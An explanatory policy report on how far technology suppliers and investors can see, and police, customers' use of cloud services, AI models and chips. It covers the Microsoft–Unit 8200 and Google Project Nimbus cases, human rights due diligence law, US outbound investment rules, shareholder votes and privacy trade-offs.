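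Such terms have limits. A cleared employee who read the logs could not lawfully tell uncleared colleagues or the public what was in them. The logs might show that Claude had summarised a file on the school, but not whether an officer checked it against a recent photograph. Even asking can cause trouble for a supplier. In February, Pentagon officials complained to reporters that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether Claude had helped in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department.

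Anthropic's strongest sanction was to withdraw Claude, but the government soon weakened that threat. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to switch. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

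## What has human rights due diligence revealed about customers?

Human rights due diligence has warned suppliers about customers before a sale, but journalists and employees have uncovered more of the abuse that followed. The two best-documented cases involve the Israeli government. In 2021 Google's staff and an outside consultant foresaw the risks of a large cloud contract before the company signed it. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had reviewed its dealings with the Israeli military and found no evidence of harm. Less than three months later, reporters described a huge store of intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

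### How the UN principles apply to customers

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not a treaty and no court enforces them, but Microsoft, Google and many other companies say they follow them. The principles cover harm by a company's customers. BSR (2021), a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, gives the example of a state that takes over a telecoms network to spy on people's calls without a legitimate reason.

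What a company should do depends on its part in the harm. In the table, a police force illegally records dissidents' phone calls, and the company is its cloud provider.

| The provider's part | Example | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its own staff search the recordings for dissidents' voices | Stop, and make amends to the victims |
| It contributes to the harm | It adapts its software so that the police can pick out dissidents more easily | Stop contributing, press the police to stop, and help to make amends |
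| The harm is directly linked to its service | The police keep the recordings on its standard storage service, without its encouragement | Press the police to stop |

A supplier of a general-purpose product is usually only directly linked to the harm, but it can come to contribute to it. In a 2017 letter about banks, the UN human rights office advised that a bank may eventually contribute to a client's continuing abuses if it knows about them and takes no reasonable steps. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider that learned about the recordings and kept renting out the storage would become a contributor.

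Under the principles, leverage is a company's ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. A cloud provider might have leverage through a contract that bans the practice, or by threatening to cut off the service. If it has too little, it should try to gain more, for example by acting with other providers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing any harm that leaving would do. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), from the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) B-Tech project on technology companies, extends the expectation to influencing peers as well as business partners.

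The usual four steps of due diligence are identifying, preventing, tracking and reporting harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adds adopting a policy at the start and providing remedy for victims at the end. OECD (2026), guidance approved in January, applies the OECD's standards to AI. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* describes it as a tool for companies that invest in, develop or use AI. Under the OECD's wider guidelines for companies, people can take complaints to offices called national contact points, which mediate but can't impose fines. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, welcomes the guidance as a useful resource but criticises the final text for leaving out many of AI's risks to people and the environment.

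### What a supplier should know, and when

Suppose an interior ministry wants to rent storage and a speech transcription service. Before signing, the provider should find out which unit will use them, what that unit has done with similar tools or powers, and whether judges supervise its wiretaps. It should talk to people the unit might target, or groups that represent them. It should also work out whether it could detect and stop misuse. If it could do neither, it has to settle its doubts before the sale.

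Once the ministry is using the service, the provider should repeat its assessment whenever something important changes, such as a coup, a war, a new surveillance law, a tenfold jump in storage, or a complaint from an employee or a journalist. The provider can do all of this without listening to any recordings.

US export rules require less of a seller than the Guiding Principles do, because a seller can usually rely on the buyer's statement if nothing looks suspicious. Under the principles, a company has to look for risks, so it falls short if it never asks. But nobody fines a company for ignoring the principles, and a provider that doesn't ask may face no consequence except embarrassment if the abuse becomes public.

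### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for moving intelligence to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The joint investigation with *The Guardian* and the Israeli news site Local Call drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

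They reported that Unit 8200 had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data, including secret and top secret material, to Azure. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit built a separate, customised area of the platform for it. By July 2025 Microsoft was storing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but it was unclear from the documents how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the unit's cloud archive to plan air strikes in Gaza.

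Microsoft had already finished its first review by then. Staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and Microsoft had reported no sign that the defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The company acknowledged that it could not see into customers' own servers or other companies' clouds, but this doesn't explain why the reviewers missed the recordings, which were reportedly on Microsoft's own cloud. According to Fortune, the company did not answer when asked whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

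The joint investigation appeared on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultant, because the reporting had raised "additional and precise allegations". The reviewers confirmed the ministry's storage in the Netherlands from Microsoft's business records. That finding is hard to reconcile with the Israeli army's statement to the reporters that Microsoft did not work with it on storing or processing data. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions.

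Microsoft has not established what the ministry's files contained, because the reviewers never opened them. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report from June 2026, says the company instead gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Any cloud provider could do this without reading a customer's data, because the customer has to prove that the use was legitimate.

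Microsoft's staff probably had enough information to suspect the problem years earlier. One intelligence source told the reporters that the company's Israeli managers knew the unit had run out of server space and wanted to store audio files, adding that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Signals intelligence units intercept communications, so a reviewer in 2021 could have asked whose calls these were and which court, if any, had approved recording them. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had not known about any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

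One problem may have been that employees in Israel knew things that headquarters did not. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that investigators from headquarters visited in spring 2026 after a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The head of the Israeli office, Alon Haimovich, left that May, and Microsoft France temporarily took over its management. Globes relied partly on unnamed sources. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) describes the departure as a move to a new career and praises the growth of the Israeli business.

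According to the leaked documents, however, Microsoft's leaders saw the unit as a lucrative customer before the war, and in 2023 the company estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Due diligence should start with accounts this large held by spy agencies.

Microsoft is now making five changes:

- It will review national security contracts more thoroughly before signing them.
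- It is checking how it oversees employees who hold security clearances outside the United States.
- It will periodically reconsider how its rules apply when circumstances change, as in a war.
- It will give employees clearer guidance on acceptable uses.
- It has opened a channel through which they can report concerns anonymously.

The change on clearances could matter most for finding out about misuse, because cleared employees may learn what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell their managers. A cleared Anthropic employee would have been under that restriction in the Maven case.

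Critics think Microsoft has explained too little. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says the June report sets no deadlines for the changes, does not mention remedy, and does not address whether the military used the data to choose targets. Employees had raised the same risks since 2024, according to the filing, and in 2025 Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests. The firings could discourage others from using the new channel.

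Ireland's Data Protection Commission may learn more because, unlike a newspaper, it can demand records. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked it to investigate. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025), the complaint cites allegations from employees that Microsoft helped to remove evidence of the surveillance from data centres in Europe.

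The data has probably moved. Globes reports that Israeli defence units have transferred much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The defence ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, reportedly on a smaller scale.

### Google and Project Nimbus

Three months before Google won a contract with the Israeli government, its staff warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into what the government did. In 2021, Google and Amazon won the contract, known as Project Nimbus and worth $1.2 billion, to provide cloud computing and AI services to the government, including the military. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes the confidential report, written in January 2021, in which Google's staff gave this warning. They also warned that the government might use Google's cloud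 to violate human rights, including in the West Bank. In the same report, they estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from the military and from private firms.

The staff recommended getting further assurances from the government, but it is unclear whether Google ever got them. BSR, which Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended that Google withhold machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept had earlier reported that by 2022 Google had made its full set of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

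Google also gave up much of its ability to act. Staff noted in a second internal report, written after Google won the contract, that any conflict between the company's terms and the government's requirements would be settled in the way most favourable to the government. Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years. Google would set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company.

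The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a reprint of an October 2025 +972 Magazine investigation, draws on a leaked version of Israel's final contract with Google and Amazon. The contract bars the companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service, and imposes heavy financial penalties if they try. It also requires them to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israel's data.

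Google says publicly that the contract is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, and that its acceptable use policy applies. Amazon's spokesperson said the company does not have "visibility into their workloads". The leaked terms suggest that even if it did, Amazon could do little without breaking the contract.

Google's staff and BSR identified the main risks months before the contract began, but the public learned about them only through leaks. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer who read parts of the first report, told The Intercept that Google's acceptance that it could not keep checking "flies against the whole idea of due diligence". The staff had not identified a particular abuse, however. Nobody has shown publicly what Google's AI tools did in any specific military operation, and the company may have no way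 to find out.

The war that began in October 2023 should have prompted a new assessment, because the military's need for data and computing power and the possible harm both grew. Google has not said publicly whether it made one. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal campaign group, told The Intercept that a company's legal risk increases if it ignores a growing danger that customers will misuse its product.

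Microsoft and Google sold to the same government, but Microsoft had a standard commercial contract and could disable services seven weeks after the newspaper story. Google and Amazon reportedly won Nimbus partly because they accepted terms that prevented them from doing this. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that Unit 8200 planned to move its recordings to Amazon once Microsoft had acted. A supplier has the most leverage before it signs, but if it refuses the contract, a competitor may offer the customer easier terms.

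### How often does due diligence work?

There seems to be no public benchmark that scores technology suppliers on how well they check their customers' use of general-purpose products. CSR.dk's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* describes one of the few studies of actual practice, a BSR brief on distributors and resellers. The brief covers the state of due diligence among these firms, the obstacles they face and the best methods. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells through such firms, paid for it. A brief of this kind can't show how many companies do due diligence well.

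Companies mostly publish descriptions of their procedures. Microsoft's June 2026 report refers to regular assessments, outside experts and consultation with vulnerable groups, but does not give the number of contracts the company reviewed, changed or refused. An outsider would need those numbers, and a count of the abuses the reviews missed, to judge whether the procedures work.

There is some evidence that suppliers turn customers away. In April 2019 Reuters reported that Microsoft had refused to supply face recognition to a California police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. The company feared that errors would lead police to detain innocent women and members of minorities more often. It had also refused to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, an organisation that rates political rights, classed as not free.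 Microsoft could judge the harm in advance because both customers had asked for a particular product for a stated purpose, whereas customers don't state a purpose when they buy storage.

Microsoft and Google may not be typical suppliers, and Israel may not be a typical customer. The public knows so much about these contracts because the companies' employees protested and insiders leaked documents. Suppliers to police forces and armies elsewhere could be missing similar abuses that no insider has exposed. The investors' filing also mentions Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company that used Microsoft's cloud and has been linked to the repression of Uyghurs.

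### How far the law reaches

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns part of the Guiding Principles into law, but it mostly leaves out what customers do with a product. The EU adopted the directive in 2024 and narrowed it in February 2026. It now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Reporting and Due Diligence Entering a New Era in the EU* (2026). It also applies to non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover, which should include the largest American cloud providers. Companies covered by the directive must comply from July 2029.

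These companies must look for harm in their own operations, in their subsidiaries and among business partners in their "chain of activities". On the customer's side, the chain includes only partners that distribute, transport or store a company's product on its behalf, so it doesn't cover a cloud customer that misuses the service. The directive also excludes the distribution of products under EU export controls once a government has authorised the export, which could exclude some advanced chips.

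The 2026 changes also reduced how much companies need to find out. According to Accountancy Europe (2026), a company no longer has to map its whole chain. It can start from reasonably available information and identify the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, calls the changes a massive rollback but still considers the directive a landmark for corporate accountability.

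Israeli officials worried about such laws long before the directive took its present form. +972 Magazine reports that, in a 2022 internal opinion, the Israeli Justice Ministry warned that French and German due diligence laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Fear of European lawsuits also helped shape the Nimbus contract. Due diligence laws therefore influenced a customer's behaviour, but the customer responded by demanding terms that left suppliers with less control.

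In the United States, the Supreme Court closed the main route for suing a supplier over a foreign government's abuses. In *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, filed in 2011, thirteen people, twelve of them Chinese nationals, alleged that the network equipment company Cisco had helped build Golden Shield, a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to find, arrest and torture followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement. A district court dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived it.

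On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco by six votes to three, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action Under Alien Tort Statute* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in US federal courts over some violations of international law, and the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue torturers. The majority held that courts cannot create new grounds for suing under the 1789 statute, and that the 1991 act does not cover those who aid and abet torture.

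The Supreme Court's decision did not depend on what Cisco knew. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had designed the system for the persecution and marketed it that way. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* reports that Cisco denies customising products to help repression. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, whose author had signed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, objects that the court could have sent the case back for judges to examine the evidence. Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Cisco Systems v. Doe* reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the majority had severely limited the chance to hold Americans liable for complicity in crimes such as torture.

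Suppliers still face other legal risks, such as criminal charges, foreign courts and data protection law. The French cement company Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to supporting the Islamic State group, which it had paid to keep its Syrian plant running. Selling software to an army is much less directly connected to a crime, and The Intercept found essentially no legal precedent on whether such sales make the seller complicit.

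A thorough assessment could become evidence against the company that wrote it. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that the existence of Google's report suggested the company knew violations were likely. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a supplier to write less down, which would leave the next reviewer with less information.

### Can sellers of general-purpose products police their use?

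Suppliers have good reasons for saying they can't follow every sale. A large cloud provider can't investigate hundreds of thousands of customers, and opening their files would break its promises to the honest ones. Refusing a customer may not protect anybody if a competitor takes the work. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group that supported Cisco, objected to imposing "massive liability" on companies for a third party's alleged abuses.

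Under the official commentary to the Guiding Principles, a company with too many business relationships to examine them all should identify where the risk is greatest, for example because of a client's circumstances or the product involved, and start there. OHCHR B-Tech's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) describes this approach as especially valuable for companies whose products many different institutions can use almost anywhere. A provider would then review an order from an intelligence agency in detail, but could rent servers to a bakery without a human rights review. Know-your-customer checks already identify the type of customer. Sorting customers by type also picks up small police forces, whose bills would be too small to draw attention.

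Companies' limited view of how their products are used after a sale also gives them a reason to investigate beforehand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that a company that waits for a leak or a whistleblower will act only after the harm has happened. The group thinks Google and Amazon already know enough about Nimbus to have a duty to act.

This answer is convincing for a state security agency that buys directly and under its own name, as Unit 8200 did, but less so when a ministry buys through a reseller or uses one account for both hospital payrolls and wiretaps. Suppliers would also have to decide which governments count as high-risk, and they may be reluctant to include their own government. The investors' filing cites reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025.

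Chip makers would find it hardest to sort customers by type, because many of their chips reach the end user through server makers and cloud providers. A chip maker could require those firms to carry out due diligence and report the results, which is roughly what the BSR brief recommends for technology sales channels. But the chip maker would first need reliable sales records from its partners, and NVIDIA's count of the chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed was reportedly 50,000 too low.

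## What can investors find out?

Investors usually know less about a company's customers than the company does, because most of what they learn comes from its managers. If NVIDIA did not have a reliable count of the chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed, it could not give one to its shareholders. How much an investor learns of what the company knows depends on the rights that come with the investment.

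### What each kind of investor sees

| Investor | Sources of information | What it learns about customers | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic investor, such as a cloud company that funds a model developer | Contract rights, joint engineering work, its own sales to the developer | Large deals, revenue, demand for computing power | What the customers use the product for |
| Venture fund with a board seat | Board papers, regular accounts, questions to managers | Names of the main customers and of those the company hopes to win | Small customers, resale, changes of use |
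| Large shareholder in a listed company | Public filings, meetings with managers | How managers say they check customers | Most customers' names |
| Index fund, which buys the shares in a market index | Public filings, the press | The revenue share of very large customers; legal risks | Almost everything else |

Suppose a start-up sells software that searches camera footage, and its largest customer is a transport ministry. A venture capitalist on the start-up's board sees the ministry's name and the value of the contract. If the managers describe the work as traffic control, the investor can ask to read the contract. But a venture capitalist may sit on eight or ten boards, and will probably not ask without some reason to suspect that the ministry shares its cameras with the police.

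Regulation FD, a US rule from 2000, also limits what managers of listed companies can tell investors in private. They can't give selected investors important facts that they have withheld from the public, unless those investors agree to keep them confidential. A pension fund can ask Microsoft's managers how they check customers, but if the managers know of a scandal big enough to move the share price, they generally can't tell the fund without also telling the public.

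Published accounts leave out most customers. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $282 billion, so the threshold was about $28 billion. Microsoft had expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, which averages less than 0.1% of its 2025 revenue per year.

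Delaware law, which governs NVIDIA and many other large American companies, lets shareholders inspect internal records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. They first need some evidence, which often comes from the press. Since 2025 the law has mostly limited them to formal documents such as board minutes, which seldom mention individual customers.

### What cloud companies learned from their AI investments

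The best evidence on strategic investors comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

FTC staff found that, besides a share of future profits, the cloud companies had obtained rights to be consulted on some of the developers' decisions, access to models and other intellectual property, and confidential technical and financial information. The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. An investor with these rights could know how fast OpenAI's revenue was growing and how many chips its next model needed without knowing which police forces used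 ChatGPT.

A cloud company may learn more about how a model is used by hosting it than by owning part of its developer. Amazon, for example, can see which accounts use Claude on its Bedrock service, though its investment staff can't freely read customers' records. Combining what it learns as a host and as an investor would show Amazon more about use, but it would alarm Amazon's competitors.

### A US rule that obliges investors to ask

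Since January 2025, US investors have had to find out what some Chinese AI companies intend to do with their products before buying a stake in them. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule covers investments in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. It bans some deals and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others within 30 days of completing them. For AI, the rule uses one test based on the system's purpose and another on the computing power used to train it.

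| Test | Investment banned | Notification required |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI system | Designed exclusively, or intended by the company, for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Designed for any of those uses without meeting the test for a ban; or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, testing computer defences or controlling robots |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 10<sup>24</sup> if the data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations |

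An investor can check the computing test against bills. Suppose a Chinese start-up has rented 100 H100 chips for a year. Even if they ran at full speed without a break, they performed at most:

100 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 31,536,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That rules out a ban under the general limit if the start-up had no other chips, but the company may still have to be reported. The purpose test is harder to apply because it depends on what the company intends. The investor can read sales presentations, customer contracts and Chinese public tenders, but a company seeking investment has a reason to describe its face-recognition system as a tool for shopping centres.

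The rule applies if the investor knew the relevant facts or had reason to know them. An investor has reason to know whatever a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed. The Treasury considers what questions the investor asked, whether it obtained written assurances, whether it looked for non-public information and searched public databases, and whether it ignored warning signs or deliberately avoided information. Unlike a chip seller, an investor that asks nothing fails this test even if it saw no red flags.

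This duty weakens once the deal is done. The investor doesn't have to keep looking for facts that would have brought the deal under the rule, but if it later gains actual knowledge of any, it has 30 days to tell the Treasury. The test generally concerns the company as it was at the time of the deal, so a fund that made a careful inquiry in 2025 is unlikely to have broken the rule if the start-up wins its first police contract in 2027.

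The programme began with a presidential order in 2023, and Congress has since written it into statute through the COINS Act, part of the defence law enacted on 18 December 2025. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that the act will extend the rule to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro regime, and to more technologies. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the existing ones apply until then, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. US investors also can't avoid a ban by knowingly directing a foreign fund to make the investment, as Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* notes.

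The Treasury will have few people to check the answers investors receive. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the department has asked for less than $10 million and permission to hire seven civilians, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). Investors therefore do most of the enforcement themselves, under threat of fines and forced sales. The rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, so index funds rarely have to ask anything.

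### What venture firms say they check

No comparable US rule requires a venture fund to ask an American start-up whether it sells to police forces. In 2021 Amnesty International, a human rights group, examined 50 of the largest venture capital firms and three accelerators, which train and fund new companies. It concluded that only one, the London firm Atomico, might have a human rights due diligence process that met the UN Guiding Principles.

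*Silicon Shadows* (2023), by Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, suggests that generative AI did not bring much change. It covered two accelerators and ten venture firms that had invested heavily in generative AI. Only one of the 12 said it looked for human rights problems when deciding whether to invest.

These surveys rely largely on what firms publish or are willing to say. Firms may not follow their published policies, and partners may ask questions in private that the surveys miss. But a venture firm has little financial reason to ask how a government uses a product, since a large government contract makes a young company more valuable whatever the use.

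### Shareholders' questions to Microsoft

Shareholders in listed companies can ask for information publicly, through a vote at the annual meeting. In 2025 a group of Microsoft shareholders asked the company to report on how well its due diligence prevented, identified and addressed customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, published by the investor network PRI, gives the proposal's wording, which let the company leave out proprietary information. Even if the proposal had passed, Microsoft's report might not have named any customers.

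Microsoft's board recommended that shareholders vote against the proposal. It argued that the report was "unnecessary" because Microsoft already had a robust programme that third parties had evaluated, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza related human rights review proposal* (2025). Less than three months earlier, Microsoft had disabled services to an Israeli military unit. Microsoft's first review had missed the unit's use of those services.

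On 5 December 2025 the proposal won 26.34% of the votes, according to Microsoft's official tally. Another proposal, about Microsoft's data centres in countries with poor human rights records, won 27.48%. The other four shareholder proposals got between 0.69% and 13.36%. Proposals of this kind are normally advisory, so even a majority would not have bound the board.

Some shareholders thought the question was biased. JLens, a Jewish investor network linked to the Anti-Defamation League, said the proposal was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel and singled that country out. It regretted that a major proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how shareholders should vote, had supported the proposal. Another Jewish group, the Jewish Investor Network, supports the 2026 proposal, and some of its members helped file it.

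The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, an order of nuns, led the refiling of a shareholder proposal on human rights due diligence at Microsoft. The order and 55 other shareholders hold more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, up from $80 million for the previous year's group, and the vote was due on 8 December 2026. They explain in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* that Microsoft's June 2026 report dealt with only one contract. The investors' own examples come largely from the press, so they have little information that an ordinary newspaper reader lacks, but the board has to answer them.

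Shareholders at other companies have asked similar questions. At Palantir in 2026, a proposal for a human rights impact assessment won 56% of the votes not held by insiders, according to one of the religious orders that filed it. Palantir's founders hold special shares with nearly half of all votes, so a majority of outside investors isn't enough to pass a proposal. At Amazon in 2019, shareholders gave far more support to an independent study of the risks of face recognition (27.5%) than to a proposal to stop selling it to governments (2.4%).

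Investors may soon find it harder to ask companies how their AI is used. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has proposed scrapping Rule 14a-8, which makes companies include eligible shareholders' proposals in the papers they send out before votes. *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Microsoft has agreed to keep accepting these proposals until the end of 2027. It did so in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that has since made the same request to Oracle, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). If the rule is scrapped, small shareholders at companies without such an agreement might have to pay to contact other owners themselves.

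### Norway's fund and the cost of an answer

Unlike most investors, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, has had an independent body that investigates the companies it holds shares in. This body, the Council on Ethics, looked for companies involved in serious abuses and recommended which ones the fund should exclude or watch. Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, made the decision. JLens reports that the fund also voted for the 2025 proposal at Microsoft.

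In 2025 the council was investigating several technology companies under its criteria for human rights and for war and conflict. The fund's six largest shareholdings were big technology companies, which made up about 10% of its value, or roughly 2.1 trillion kroner (€180 billion), according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg warned in October that a fund unable to own the world's largest companies "can hardly remain a global index fund".

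On 4 November parliament voted to suspend the council's recommendations and Norges Bank's decisions under the old guidelines until Norway had a new framework. Stoltenberg's other reasons included a more dangerous world and the blurring line between civilian and military technology. The fund's exclusion of the American machinery maker Caterpillar had also annoyed the US State Department. But the size of the fund's technology holdings mattered, because the council might have reached a conclusion the fund could not afford to act on.

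A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed that the council keep assessing companies independently but stop recommending what to do about them, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Norges Bank would choose the response and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them would stay public.

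Separating the investigation from the decision could help the council report uncomfortable facts, since a finding against Microsoft would no longer come with advice to sell. But it gives the decision to a bank whose main task is to earn a return. *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the committee would also let economic considerations override ethical ones. The opinion article *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (Schjerva, 2026) argues that Google, Microsoft and Tesla could in practice be largely safe from exclusion.

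The government has not yet decided and will consult on the report before making a proposal, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). Most of the argument so far has been about the committee's plan to allow investment in some makers of nuclear weapons. Two parties that usually support the government oppose that plan.

### Can investors demand better information, or should they sell?

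Investors can sometimes get a company to publish what it already knows. Before the 2025 shareholder vote, Microsoft filed with the SEC, as shareholder material, a message telling employees about its new reporting channel and stronger checks before signing contracts. Employee protests and press coverage may have mattered more than the proposal, but the vote gave the company a reason to explain itself to investors by a fixed date. Shareholders could also ask how many contracts Microsoft has reviewed and how many it has refused, which its reports leave out.

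Demands for disclosure don't help investors when the company has no information, as with Microsoft software on an army's own servers, or when only employees with security clearances have the information.

An investor has the most power before it invests. A venture fund could require a start-up to tell the board before it sells to a police force or an army, and to include a right of inspection in those contracts. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business, requires the companies it funds to meet environmental and social standards and report on them each year. But a popular start-up can choose an investor that asks for less.

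Opponents of divestment argue that an investor that sells its shares loses its vote and its meetings with the company, while the buyer may never ask about customers. The company loses no money directly, because the buyer pays the seller. LO (2026), from Norway's largest trade union confederation, still treats divestment as a necessary part of responsible investment, and applies the UN Guiding Principles to minority shareholders too. Managers have less reason to answer an investor they know will never leave. When Norway's fund excludes a company, it publishes its reasons, so other investors can learn from its research.

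The value of keeping an investment depends on what the investor can find out. An index fund that sells its Microsoft shares loses its vote and perhaps a meeting with managers, who could tell it little in private. A venture fund with a board seat would lose much better information by selling, but it usually can't sell until the company goes public or finds a buyer. A cloud company that has invested in a model developer is in the strongest position, because it can keep its stake and still refuse to host a particular use.

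## What does supplier visibility cost in privacy and competition?

A supplier that learns more about what its customers do holds more information about them, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The information can end up with the supplier's own product teams, a government or a competitor. Collecting it also takes money and time, which a small cloud company can spare less easily than a large one.

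### What the records give away

Suppose a company rents 40 AI chips to run a counselling service where people in distress write to an AI model at night. The cloud provider's telemetry contains no names or messages, but it still shows roughly how many people use the service and at what hours. It also shows that use fell by half in the week after a newspaper criticised the service, which the company might not have told even its shareholders.

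Know-your-customer (KYC) checks also give the supplier copies of the directors' passports, their home addresses and a chart of the shareholders. These records are not very sensitive for a counselling start-up, but for a news site run by exiles, the chart could name a businessman who quietly funds it and whose relatives still live in the country the exiles left. A security service would want these records whether or not the news site had ever misused a chip.

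Usage logs expose the most, because they can contain what people wrote to the counselling service. A supplier that reads the logs to check on its customer is mostly reading private messages from people who have no contract with the cloud provider or the model developer, and who may not know that either company is involved.

### What privacy law lets a supplier do

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separates the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles it for the controller. A cloud provider is normally the processor of its customers' files, but according to DataGuidance it is the controller of some of the data it needs to sign a contract. It can therefore keep a director's passport for a KYC check if it has a legal ground, but it can't open the counselling messages on its own initiative.

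Under the GDPR, a cloud provider that processes personal data for a customer may act only on the customer's documented instructions, unless EU or member state law requires otherwise. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national privacy regulators, restated this in a 2024 opinion and noted that a contract cannot override the law. A US government order does not fall under the exception. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the board accepts contracts that mention orders from governments outside the EU, but this wording does not by itself excuse the provider from its GDPR duties. A US rule that required providers to inspect workloads would put them in conflict with European law. The November 2026 rule on remote access mostly avoids this problem, since a provider can count a customer's chips and identify its parent company without reading the customer's files.

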